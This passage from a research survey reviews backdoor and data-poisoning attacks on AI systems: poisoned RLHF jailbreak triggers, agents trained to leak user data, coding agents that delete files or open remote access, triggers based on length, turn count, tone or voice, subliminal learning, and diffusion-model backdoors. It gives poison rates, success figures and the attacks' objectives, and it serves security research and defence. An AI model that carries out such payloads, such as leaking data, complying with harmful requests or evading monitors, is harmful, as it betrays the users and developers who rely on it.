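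Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used poisoned feedback to plant a trigger word that acted as a universal jailbreak, unlocking harmful answers in general instead of the answer to one particular forbidden request. A later contest challenged teams to find backdoors of this kind. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, describe Rando and Tramèr's backdoor as generalising far beyond what supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone achieves.

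Changing the language model takes more poison than fooling the reward model. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting away from its starting point, with a strength $\beta$. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model refuses a harmful request 999 times out of 1,000, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The reward model ranks the answers as the attacker wants if it scores compliance even slightly higher than refusal. But for the language model to comply half the time, the gap between the scores must reach $0.2 \times \ln 999 \approx 1.4$, which means the reward model must assign a probability of about 80% to annotators preferring compliance.

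Training may also never get near this ideal, because the language model learns only from answers that it generates itself. Suppose it generates 100,000 answers, 0.5% of the prompts contain the trigger, and it complies with one in 1,000 of those. It would then comply less than once on average in 500 answers to triggered prompts, so the corrupted reward would have almost nothing to reinforce. With the trigger in 5% of the prompts, it would comply about five times, and each time it was rewarded, it would become more likely to comply again. DPO doesn't have this problem, because the attacker's preferred answer is already in the data.

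### Records of agents at work

Developers often train an AI agent on records of a stronger agent using websites and software tools. *Malice in Agentland* compared three ways to attack this process, each meant to make the trained agent send a user's private information to the attacker's server. The attacker could insert poisoned records into the training data, release a backdoored model that the developer then trains on clean data, or tamper with the websites and tools the stronger agent uses while being recorded. In the third attack, hidden text tricks the stronger agent into leaking data, and the agent trained on the recording learns to do the same.

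Boisvert and colleagues tested agents on customer service (τ-Bench) and on using websites (WebArena).

| Attacker's way in | Task | Poison | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Customer service | 100 of about 4,000 records | 97.1% |
| Training records | Websites | 454 added to about 45,000 | 99.1% |
| Backdoored model, then clean training | Customer service | 50% when planted | Above 90% |
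| Backdoored model, then clean training | Websites | 25% when planted | 100% |
| Compromised tool | Customer service | 200 of about 4,000 records | 100% |
| Compromised web pages | Websites | 1,242 of about 54,000 records | 91.7% |

In customer service, the attack never worked with 40 poisoned records, but its success rate jumped from 1% with 80 to 97% with 100. With 200 poisoned records, agents of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked data more than 99% of the time, compared with 47% for a 3-billion-parameter agent. The wording of the trigger mattered more than model size. On websites, a readable phrase worked 98.2% of the time at a 5% poison rate, while a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length worked 8.4% of the time.

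The attacks through tools and web pages resemble ordinary malicious prompts, because the trigger was the same text that had tricked the stronger agent. But training on the recordings made the weaker agents far more likely to follow this text, which they had previously followed only 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on websites.

Backdoors in downloaded models survived clean training much better here than in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. The very high poison rates used to plant them may partly explain this.

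When the attacker had altered the training records, poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as cleanly trained ones, so a developer who watched only task success would not have noticed the attack. In the tests with compromised tools and pages, the poisoned agent's success rate in customer service was 43.8%, compared with 22.6% for an agent that hadn't been fine-tuned. This shows that the training helped, but it doesn't rule out some harm from the poison.

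Defences applied while the agent was running did little better than the filters for training data. One method detects unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's parameters. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless website tasks. GPT-5 mini, asked to judge the agent's actions, caught every attack in the website tasks with no false alarms. In the customer-service tasks, it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless actions. Sending customer data is a normal part of customer service, so a judge has to know what the customer asked for to recognise an attack.

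### Coding agents that run the payload

A backdoored coding agent can do more damage, because it usually has the user's permission to run commands. Hu and colleagues planted such a backdoor through pretraining. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and Northeastern University, instead assumes an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as an improved version. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published on Microsoft's security blog the same month, warns of the same danger.

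Syros and colleagues used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The trigger was a fixed keyword in text that the agent reads while working, such as a file in a code repository. The payload deleted the user's files, leaked the commands they typed, or opened the computer to remote control. The agent issued the payload as a standard tool call, so the software around the model ran it like any other command.

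The attack needed many poisoned records to work beyond its training tasks. With about 240 poisoned records alongside 2,400 clean ones, it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training but never on five unfamiliar repositories. With 600, it worked on those repositories in 33% to 63% of trials, and with 1,200, in 84% to 95%. To tie the payload to the trigger, the team also added a clean record for each poisoned one, identical up to the point where the trigger would have appeared. With these included, the 1,200 poisoned records made up a quarter of the training data.

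Boisvert and colleagues needed far fewer records, but their customer-service test used the same shop setting as the training data. Syros and colleagues kept the clean data fixed, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned records from the effect of their share of the data.

These models write out their reasoning before acting, and the poisoned records included reasoning that acknowledged the trigger and the payload. Without those passages, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 95% to 1% in the smaller model and from 84% to zero in the larger one. Reading a model's reasoning could therefore reveal the attack, at least until attackers learn to succeed without such passages.

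Fine-tuning also made the agents worse at programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised it to 40.9% but left the backdoor intact. The larger model's score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was still 47.3% after 22 steps, although it is close to the original score excluding tasks on which the model ran out of time. Some of the loss may be unrelated to the backdoor, since Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which clean fine-tuning lowered the scores of models of this size by about five points.

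The backdoor also worked in other agent software, though less reliably. The training records came from Claude Code, where the backdoor worked in 97% of trials with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. In Codex, which runs commands through a differently structured tool, the rates were 37% and 63%. An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one product. When the team made it depend on a tool found only in Claude Code, the keyword never triggered it without that tool, although the larger model still issued the payload in 1% of trials with neither the keyword nor the tool.

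Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, designed a slower attack for agents that remember earlier conversations. The trigger is a combination of ordinary words from one field, such as the names of two livestreaming programs, so the intended victims set it off themselves. The agent looks up what it has stored about the user and hides it in what looks like a search request to the attacker's server. The server replies with relevant advice that also steers the conversation towards missing details. For example, it might mention that connection speeds vary by region and provider, so that the agent asks where the user lives. Planting each trigger took 2,500 examples. Zhang and Pei acknowledge that a strict list of permitted servers reduces the danger, but people who run open models on their own computers often have no such list.

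### Long answers and insecure code

Some payloads cost money by making responses longer, without doing anything visibly wrong. Some companies charge about five times as much for a token that a model writes as for one that it reads. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, poisoned 2% of the training examples that asked for short summaries. This taught models to write long summaries when such a request contained a harmless phrase such as "Tell me seriously". The phrase made legal case summaries 6.2 to 7.3 times as long and news article summaries 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. In clean models, it changed the length by less than 7%.

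The bill grows by a smaller factor than the summary because it also covers the input. Suppose a user submits 1,000 tokens and expects a 50-token summary, at a price of one unit per token read and five per token written. The expected cost is 1,250 units. If the summary is seven times as long, the cost is 2,750 units, or 2.2 times as much. The longer summaries were still accurate, so quality checks would not reveal the attack. Users could also trigger it by accident. In another version, Li and colleagues trained models to respond at length to "briefly" but not to "tersely", and the effect spread to other words for brevity.

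Getting a model to write insecure code is an older goal of poisoning. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks on code completion in which poisoned files in public repositories teach a model to suggest vulnerable code for particular functions. One such attack, TrojanPuzzle, targets specific calls to outside software. The survey also cites an early test in which GitHub Copilot wrote insecure code in about 40% of scenarios without any known attack. A user who finds a security hole in generated code therefore has little reason to suspect poisoning, and an experiment on these attacks needs a clean model for comparison.

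*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studied coding agents that modify their own tools to score better on a benchmark. The benchmark was poisoned so that some tasks could be passed only by including a backdoor in the solution. The best-scoring agent that emerged wrote the backdoor into 12 of 30 solutions to new tasks. However, neither of the models tested evolved tools that inserted the backdoor by default.

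### Poison that reinforcement learning rewards

In the experiments of Lai and colleagues, clean reinforcement learning led models to consult an attacker's tool far more often, and the tool's replies could also plant a bias. The tool returned the right answer to a test question together with an advertisement and a request to copy it. The training method scores a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward $r_g$ with the group's average:

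$$A_g = r_g - \bar{r}$$

If three of four answers are wrong and earn 0, and the one that used the tool earns 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the successful answer gets an advantage of 0.75. Every token in that answer gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the advertisement along with the solution.

Qwen3-8B remained biased even without the tool. On 103 new questions about 3D printers, mentions of the advertised brand rose from 7% to 68%, and mentions of the model's previous favourite fell from 64% to 21%. When the attack used insecure code instead of an advertisement, the share of insecure programs on new requests rose from 6% to 72%, compared with 2% for an unpoisoned model. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement, but it still sent its questions to the attacker's server.

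The attack works only if the model has internet access during training and a server stays online throughout, so a developer could stop it by restricting the network. Detecting the attack in the transcripts is harder. A safety classifier flagged 13 of 409 answers, but none of the 13 had used the attacker's tool. A language model acting as auditor flagged 22 answers, and only one was a real case.

*Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes an attack that poisons only the prompts used in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, such as the results of sums. A poisoned prompt contains rules and a few demonstrations that lead the model to solve the checkable problem only when it also produces something harmful. The checker checks only the solution, so it rewards the harmful text too. The attack had almost no effect on the model's training performance, so a developer watching the scores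 would have seen nothing unusual.

An attacker who controls training can also make a model show correct reasoning and then give a wrong answer. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) does this with poisoned SFT followed by reinforcement learning with a specially designed reward. Reading the reasoning would expose the coding agents in *Kerkoporta*, but it would expose this model only if the reader also compared the reasoning with the answer.

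## Can a backdoor work without a fixed trigger phrase?

A phrase like "copper heron" suits an attacker because hardly anyone types it by accident and no clean document contradicts the rule attached to it. But its rarity also makes it easier to detect. A program can delete words to which a language model assigns low probability before the message reaches the assistant. The phrase also occurs far more often in the poisoned data than in normal text. When Draganov and colleagues ran a simple word-frequency filter on a published backdoor dataset whose trigger was "BadMagick", it flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones.

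Some backdoors worked without a fixed trigger phrase even before the BUGS workshop. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) cites two attacks from 2021, one triggered by writing style and the other by sentence structure. Defences have changed more slowly. Liu, Li and colleagues point out in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) that most detection methods still assume a backdoor will show up as a local oddity in the text, a large shift in the output or a trigger that an auditor can recover.

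### Moods and people

Triggers can be ordinary language. Yan and colleagues planted a hidden instruction in Alpaca that any question about Joe Biden could activate. Hu and colleagues' agents responded to any file path containing "anthropic". Liu and colleagues used a tone of voice as the trigger, which doesn't depend on any particular word.

A backdoor can use emotional tone as its trigger instead of a fixed phrase. In one study, researchers sorted emotions by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant and calm or agitated. A language model then rewrote 364 of about 36,400 Alpaca instructions in an emotional tone, such as hostile and impatient, producing eight versions of each. The researchers kept the version closest in meaning to the original and paired it with the attacker's response. The attack worked more than 98.25% of the time on four fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters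 each.

One of the published hostile instructions contains swear words and a sentence in capitals, so the models might have learned those features instead of the tone. To check, the team removed emotion from triggered requests while keeping their meaning. None of the word-level features it examined could fully explain when the payload appeared. But tone is an imprecise trigger. If irritation made the shopping assistant recommend Norvane, customers annoyed about a leaking washing machine would set it off, and the company would soon notice.

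A named person can become a trigger even if the training data never mentions them. Draganov and colleagues told a model to admire Ronald Reagan while it paraphrased Alpaca's prompts, and separately told it to admire Catholicism while it wrote the answers. They deleted every example in which they could detect either subject and mixed 25,000 of the rest with 25,000 clean examples. Models fine-tuned on this mixture, including GPT-4.1, named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan.

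This backdoor was also imprecise, since mentioning the United States instead of Reagan raised the rate too, though by less. The attack worked much worse when the team swapped the trigger and payload, making Catholicism the trigger and admiration for Reagan the payload. An attacker therefore can't count on this method to work for every pairing of trigger and payload.

### Length, turns and voices

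The trigger can also be a property of the conversation. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process a text's tokens in parallel, so they need an extra signal for the order of the tokens, and this signal also carries information about the text's length. The team poisoned training data with ordinary texts above a certain length, each paired with the attacker's answer. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91.4% of the time on average. The main test was sorting news into topics, where a clean model would have chosen the attacker's topic about 25% of the time.

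To find out what the model had learned to measure, the team took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, too short for a 90-token trigger, and changed only the position numbers that the model received. Adding 80 to every number made no difference, and the attacker's topic still appeared 24.2% of the time. Multiplying the gaps between positions by two raised the rate to 81.7%, and multiplying them by three raised it to 100%. If a text has $T$ tokens and the gap is $k$, the distance from the first token to the last is

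$$d = k\,(T-1)$$

For a text of 40 tokens, $d$ is 39 normally, 78 with doubled gaps and 117 with tripled gaps. The model was responding to the distance between tokens, as expected from how most current models represent position.

A model with a backdoor triggered by text length can't judge length exactly. A backdoor for one length also responded to texts a token longer or shorter. Training on texts of nearly the right length made the trigger more precise but lowered the attack success rate (ASR). Ordinary training data may also contain texts of the chosen length with normal answers. Increasing the number of these from 20 to 100 lowered the ASR from 96.9% to 78.1% for an exact length, but only from 98.0% to 94.9% for any length above a threshold.

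A threshold is useful to an attacker because a long conversation will eventually cross it. Wen and colleagues trained a model to email the conversation to an attacker when that happens, but they call the attack a proof of concept and warn that its reliability depends on the model and the format of its tool calls.

The number of replies in a conversation can also serve as the trigger. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) made models behave normally for eight replies and give a fixed response from the ninth onwards. A company that tests only shorter conversations would miss the backdoor. The attacker tampers with the code that calculates the training loss and leaves the dataset unchanged, so filtering the data can't help.

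In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor whose trigger is a word the model itself produces. The attacker asks an innocent question, for example about volcanoes or bank accounts, that leads the model to use the word "dormant". If the next request is harmful, the model complies instead of refusing. In the smallest attack, 50 of the 1,000 training conversations contained both the word and a harmful answer, and matching conversations without the word ended in a refusal.

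The team reports success rates only for conversations in which the word appeared. With those 50 poisoned examples, Google's Gemma model always complied after using the word, but it used the word in only 22% of conversations. The combined success rate was therefore

$$0.22 \times 1.00 = 22\%$$

For Llama 2, it was $0.60 \times 0.94$, or about 56%. The team deliberately chose questions that often failed to bring out the word, so that it could also study conversations where the word didn't appear. The team reports that better questions bring out the word almost every time.

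The attacker's opening questions may have become a weak trigger themselves. When Gemma did not use the trigger word after one of these questions, it still complied with about 17% of harmful requests, compared with 1% after an ordinary conversation. Accidental activation matters less here than with a trigger based on emotional tone, because the backdoor has an effect only if someone makes a harmful request.

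A person's voice can trigger a backdoor in a speech model. Normal training teaches a speech recogniser to ignore who is speaking, so Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (*You Are the Trigger*, 2026) first trained theirs to identify speakers as well as transcribe them. They then fine-tuned it on recordings of the actor Judi Dench, all labelled "I am hacked", along with correctly labelled recordings of other people. Two minutes of Dench's real speech were enough to implant the backdoor when supplemented with 18 minutes of cloned speech. They tested the model on real recordings of Dench from other sessions.

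In another version, the recogniser transcribed the target speaker's words and added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer. The request appeared in 96.9% of the transcripts, and AI agents that received them made the transfer up to 87.5% of the time in a simulated bank.

The voice backdoor had visible side effects. Whisper-medium, an OpenAI speech recogniser, got 13.2% of words wrong on one standard benchmark, up from 6.7%. The smallest version of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes audio directly, produced the payload on 26% of that benchmark's clips, although the rate varied greatly between runs. Further fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor.

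The table gives the main results for these four attacks. The range for "dormant" covers the runs with 50 poisoned examples.

| Trigger | What the attacker must control | Attack success | Payload without the trigger | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the input | Some training data | Above 96% | No more than chance on much shorter texts | 12 billion parameters |
| Ninth reply onwards | Training code | 96.0% to 99.4% | At most 0.11% | 8 billion |
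| "Dormant" in the model's last answer | Some training data | 83.8% to 100%, once the word appears | At most 2% after ordinary conversation | 7 billion, plus a version of DeepSeek-R1 |
| Judi Dench's voice | Fine-tuning process | 77.4% to 97.0% | At most 3.8% for other celebrities | 7 billion |

Some published backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase depend on software outside the model. In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026) made a model's reasoning worsen in stages as the user mentioned more of the attacker's chosen words. A separate program counts the words and sends the model the stage to use, so the attacker also needs access to the software that runs the model.

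### Fine-tuning as the trigger

An attacker who publishes a checkpoint can expect many users to fine-tune it. *Watch your steps* (2025) introduced a backdoor that stays inactive until they do. The attacker simulates the user's training and adjusts the published model so that this training will bring out the payload. With one simulated step, the objective is roughly

$$\min_\theta \; D(\theta, \theta_0) \;+\; \lambda\, \ell_{\text{payload}}\big(\theta - \eta \nabla \ell_{\text{user}}(\theta)\big)$$

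The first term, $D$, measures how much the outputs of the published model $\theta$ differ from those of the original $\theta_0$, and it keeps the published model looking normal. The expression in brackets is the model after a user takes one training step of size $\eta$ on their own loss $\ell_{\text{user}}$. The second term is small when this updated model is likely to produce the payload, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight.

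The attacker has to guess $\ell_{\text{user}}$. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a third term makes the attack less sensitive to the user's settings. *Watch your steps* reports that the payload still activated under most variations in the data, learning rate and optimiser. But the survey notes that the attack needs a lot of extra computation and was tested only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

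Tests of the downloaded checkpoint won't reveal this backdoor, but tests after fine-tuning may. Once active, the payload no longer depends on a rare prompt, so it is easier to find than a conventional backdoor. The survey also describes an attack triggered by quantisation, which rounds a model's parameters so that the model fits on a smaller computer.

Image models have the same weakness. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) plants a backdoor in a vision encoder, the part of a model that turns pictures into numbers, and suppresses it before release. The attack is designed to work when users retrain the whole encoder, whereas some earlier attacks relied on users leaving part of it unchanged or training on similar pictures.

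### Poison that doesn't contain the payload

Apart from the Reagan example, all the poisoned data so far in this section shows the payload openly. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt even though neither appeared in the pretraining data. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same method.

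Training on a text moves the model's parameters in a certain direction, given by the gradient of the loss. The team searched for other texts that would move them in nearly the same direction as the secret would. If $x_s$ is the secret prompt, $y_s$ the secret response and $x_p$ a poisoned text, the search maximises

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell(y_s \mid x_s),\; \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_p)\big)$$

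This cosine equals one when both gradients point the same way. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the team adjusted the probability of each possible token at each position and then drew tokens from those probabilities.

The poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. For the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was about $10^{-55}$. That number makes the backdoor look more effective than it is, because the test counts a success whenever a secret token is among the model's most likely next tokens, for example the top 20. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token has a probability of about 0.0004 of being in the top 20. Five successes out of five would therefore have a probability of about $10^{-17}$ by chance, even if the model never ranked any of those tokens first. Such a result is enough to show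 that somebody used a dataset, but an attacker usually needs the model to produce the whole payload.

The attacker also has to know the victim's tokeniser and the model's general design. Poison made with one size of model worked on the other sizes. But the texts are mostly gibberish, and a standard quality classifier rejected all of them. The published example also repeats fragments of the secret text, such as "Hop Walter", but never the full text.

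### Subliminal learning

Poison can look much more natural if another language model writes it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, often came to prefer the same animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues used a variation on this experiment to teach a model German through lists of numbers.

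The effect largely depends on both models starting from the same parameters. When researchers trained a Qwen model on numbers written by GPT-4o, it almost disappeared. A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the first model, the teacher, has parameters $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change that makes it love owls. The second model, the student, starts at $\theta_0$ and learns to imitate the teacher's numbers. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how small changes to the parameters affect those numbers. If training minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student's first step is

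$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it, even though the numbers have nothing to do with owls. A student with different initial parameters has a different $J$, so the guarantee doesn't hold. The calculation also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, so it doesn't directly cover the many experiments in which the teacher only received an instruction.

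Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a correction to them, whose complexity is limited by a setting called rank. In one experiment, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. In their experiments, training all the parameters didn't transfer the preference.

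The context also had to match the one used in training. The student had trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which tells the model its name. Without that instruction, the rate at rank 32 was only 12.9%. The instruction had thus become an unintended trigger.

Clarke and colleagues found that their German backdoor could also form when they trained all the parameters of a small Gemma model, though in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued. Subliminal learning can therefore happen without LoRA, but an attacker who can't choose the training method has little reason to rely on subliminal learning.

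Draganov and colleagues avoided the need for a shared starting model by using answers to ordinary requests instead of numbers. They suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining. In line with this, the attack worked better with open-ended requests, where the teacher's wording can vary more. But the results were hard to predict. With Gemma-3 as the teacher, a preference for Reagan reached 96% in Qwen3-14B, 74% in Llama-3.1-8B and 6% in Gemma-4-12B. A preference for Catholicism reached 12% in the same Qwen model.

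### Triggers that the model infers

A model may also learn a trigger by generalising from its training data. Betley and colleagues introduced the term "inductive backdoor" in 2025 for cases in which a model learns both the trigger and the payload this way. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the robot in the first film. The training data contained only the benevolent goals, and the model filled in the rest of the pattern from what it already knew about the films.

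This depends on the victim's general knowledge, which may make larger models more vulnerable. Clarke and colleagues took their outdated bird names from Betley and colleagues, who had found a much stronger effect in GPT-4.1 than in open models. Such data may be easier to filter than it sounds. When Draganov and colleagues described two of Betley and colleagues' datasets to a language-model judge, it identified every poisoned example. A word-frequency filter caught none of the poisoned examples in the dataset about Israeli dishes.

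Models can develop triggers that no attacker planted. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three ways to prevent or reduce the broadly harmful behaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause, including mixing harmless data into the training set. The models then passed standard tests but could still misbehave when a prompt resembled their original training data. These accidental triggers are hard to list in advance.

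Clarke and colleagues tested how far a trigger's effect extends to similar instructions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant cheating on small tasks after an opening instruction explicitly told it to cheat. Some developers use such instructions to try to keep a model from learning to cheat in general. When every example had this instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful under the same instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the examples were replaced with the model's own honest answers under a normal instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an instruction that resembled the cheating one but never appeared in training, the rate was 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for the original model. These are the highest rates reached during each run, so the final models may have been less harmful.

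The honest examples strengthened the backdoor for the same reason that lists of numbers for other users tied German to the name Michael. The team offers a formula for this effect, in which $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

$L$ is the share of the payload that the model learns to connect with the trigger. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is still 0.03.

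The team chose these values to illustrate the German experiment, so the fit is weak evidence for the explanation. The formula also fails for a Gemma model that learned German from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. But the formula correctly implies that the kind of clean data matters. When the team replaced the honest answers with general instructions from Alpaca, the rate of harmful answers was 9.7%, and with maths problems it was 6.0%. The kind of clean data also mattered in a small digit classifier, where clean examples of the poisoned digits raised the ASR on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%, while the same number of clean examples of those other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

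The experiments used language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and didn't cover pretraining. An attacker who supplies only the poisoned data can't be sure the developer will add the right clean data. The attacker could supply the clean data too, perhaps as a separate dataset, and a developer who tested each dataset alone might find nothing wrong with either.

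## How are image-generating diffusion models backdoored and defended?

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. In training, a program blends each image $x$ with random noise:

$$x_a = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean 0 and variance 1 in every pixel, and $a$ is the share of the signal's variance that the blend keeps, from 1 (the clean image) down to almost 0 (pure noise). A network called the denoiser receives the blend and estimates $\varepsilon$. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts part of the estimated noise at each of many steps until a picture remains. If the model takes prompts, the denoiser also receives a numerical representation of the prompt.

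### A trigger in the starting noise

BadDiffusion, the attack that Chou and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a different blend for the poisoned training examples:

$$x'_a = \sqrt{a}\,x + (1-\sqrt{a})\,r + \sqrt{1-a}\;\varepsilon$$

Now $x$ is the attacker's target image, and $r$ is an ordinary training image with the trigger stamped on it, such as a grey box or a pair of glasses. The blend has mean $\sqrt{a}\,x + (1-\sqrt{a})\,r$ and variance $1-a$. As $a$ falls, the trigger image gradually replaces the target. At the noisy end, the blend is noise centred on $r$ instead of on zero.

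Pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white). If a pixel is 0.8 in the target and −0.4 in the trigger image, then at the step where $a = 0.25$, whose square root is 0.5, the usual blend has a mean of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and the poisoned blend has a mean of $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times (-0.4) = 0.2$. Both have a standard deviation of about 0.87 (a variance of 0.75), so one pixel gives almost no information about the trigger, but the denoiser processes thousands of pixels that all shift in the same pattern.

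The attacker also trains the denoiser to predict the noise plus a multiple of the trigger image, $\varepsilon + c\,r$, when it is given a poisoned blend. When the steps are small, $c$ is about $\sqrt{1-a}/2$, or 0.43 in this example. Each generation step then removes a little of the trigger image along with the noise, and the picture drifts from $r$ towards the target. The user's unmodified program does this once somebody has added the trigger to the starting noise.

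On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, poisoning 5% of the data was enough to implant a backdoor for most combinations of trigger and target. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public model for 50 passes through the data, although ten were sometimes enough. On larger pictures of faces, poisoning 20% of the data made a model generate a cat when the noise contained a pair of glasses.

The attacker has to control the training procedure as well as the data, so the most likely route is to publish a poisoned checkpoint. The attacker also has to get the trigger into the starting noise, which is difficult because the user's program normally generates that noise. The attack is more plausible when a model repairs damaged photographs, since a stranger may supply the photograph. Chou and colleagues found that the trigger also worked on this task.

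*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) widened the choice of triggers and payloads. Its trigger can be a patch or a whole picture, such as Hello Kitty, mixed faintly into the noise. The payload can be one fixed image, any image from a class the model already draws, or any image from a class outside its training data. On faces, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 96.9% for a class the model already draws and always exceeded 98% for a class outside its training data. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that TrojDiff gives the trigger its own schedule, while BadDiffusion ties it to the noise schedule. TrojDiff also needs a special generation procedure whenever the trigger is present, which makes it harder to use against someone who runs their own software.

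*VillanDiffusion* replaced BadDiffusion's fixed coefficients with general functions of the step $t$:

$$x'_t = \hat\alpha(t)\,x + \hat\rho(t)\,r + \hat\beta(t)\,\varepsilon$$

BadDiffusion is the case where $\hat\alpha = \sqrt{a}$, $\hat\rho = 1-\sqrt{a}$ and $\hat\beta = \sqrt{1-a}$. The general version also covers models that add noise to the image without weakening it, and faster samplers (the procedures that carry out the generation steps). Many of these samplers are deterministic, meaning they add no fresh noise between steps. A deterministic sampler gives the denoiser's estimate half as much weight, so the correction for the trigger has to be twice as large. BadDiffusion fails with deterministic samplers because it doesn't make this adjustment.

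An independent test suggests the generalisation is only partial. In *BackdoorDM*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences, and measured the average squared difference between the generated picture and the attacker's target. This difference rose from 0.02 to 0.36 for BadDiffusion when they switched to the faster DDIM sampler, and from 0.03 to 0.14 for VillanDiffusion with each of three other samplers. Both attacks also did poorly on larger pictures of faces, even with 50% poison, although Lin and colleagues trained for only half as long as Chou and colleagues.

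### A trigger in the prompt

Text-to-image models offer a more convenient trigger, because users often copy prompts from strangers. The attacker's objective again has two parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \big\lVert M_\theta(y \oplus t, \varepsilon) - M(y^{*}, \varepsilon)\big\rVert^2 + \big\lVert M_\theta(y, \varepsilon) - M(y, \varepsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the clean model, $M_\theta$ is the altered model, $y$ is a prompt, $t$ is the trigger, and $y^{*}$ is the prompt that describes the payload. The altered model should generate what the clean model would generate for $y^{*}$ when the trigger is present, and what the clean model would generate for $y$ when it is absent.

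An attacker can pursue this goal by targeting different parts of the system. Lin and colleagues compared five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model, each meant to replace a dog with a cat in the generated image. They used GPT-4o to assess whether a cat appeared and how much of the rest of the prompt the image still reflected.

| Attack | Part altered | Poisoned examples | ASR | Rest of the prompt kept | Time needed |
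|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | 25,600 | 96.8% | 5.5% | 5 minutes |
| BadT2I | Denoiser | 500 | 40.3% | 82.2% | 3.9 hours |
| EvilEdit | Links between words and image regions in the denoiser | None | 61.1% | 85.3% | 17 seconds |
| Textual inversion | One added word | 6 | 88.7% | 30.3% | 39 minutes |
| DreamBooth | Denoiser, by personalisation | 6 | 51.3% | 60.2% | 44 minutes |

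The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers before it reaches the denoiser. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) introduced the first backdoors in text-to-image models by altering only the encoder. The trigger is a character from another alphabet that looks like an ordinary letter, and the encoder learns to give any prompt containing it the same representation as the attacker's description. This in effect replaces the whole prompt, so the cat nearly always appears while the beach or sofa the user asked for disappears. When the payload was a black-and-white style instead, the attack kept 65.9% of the other content.

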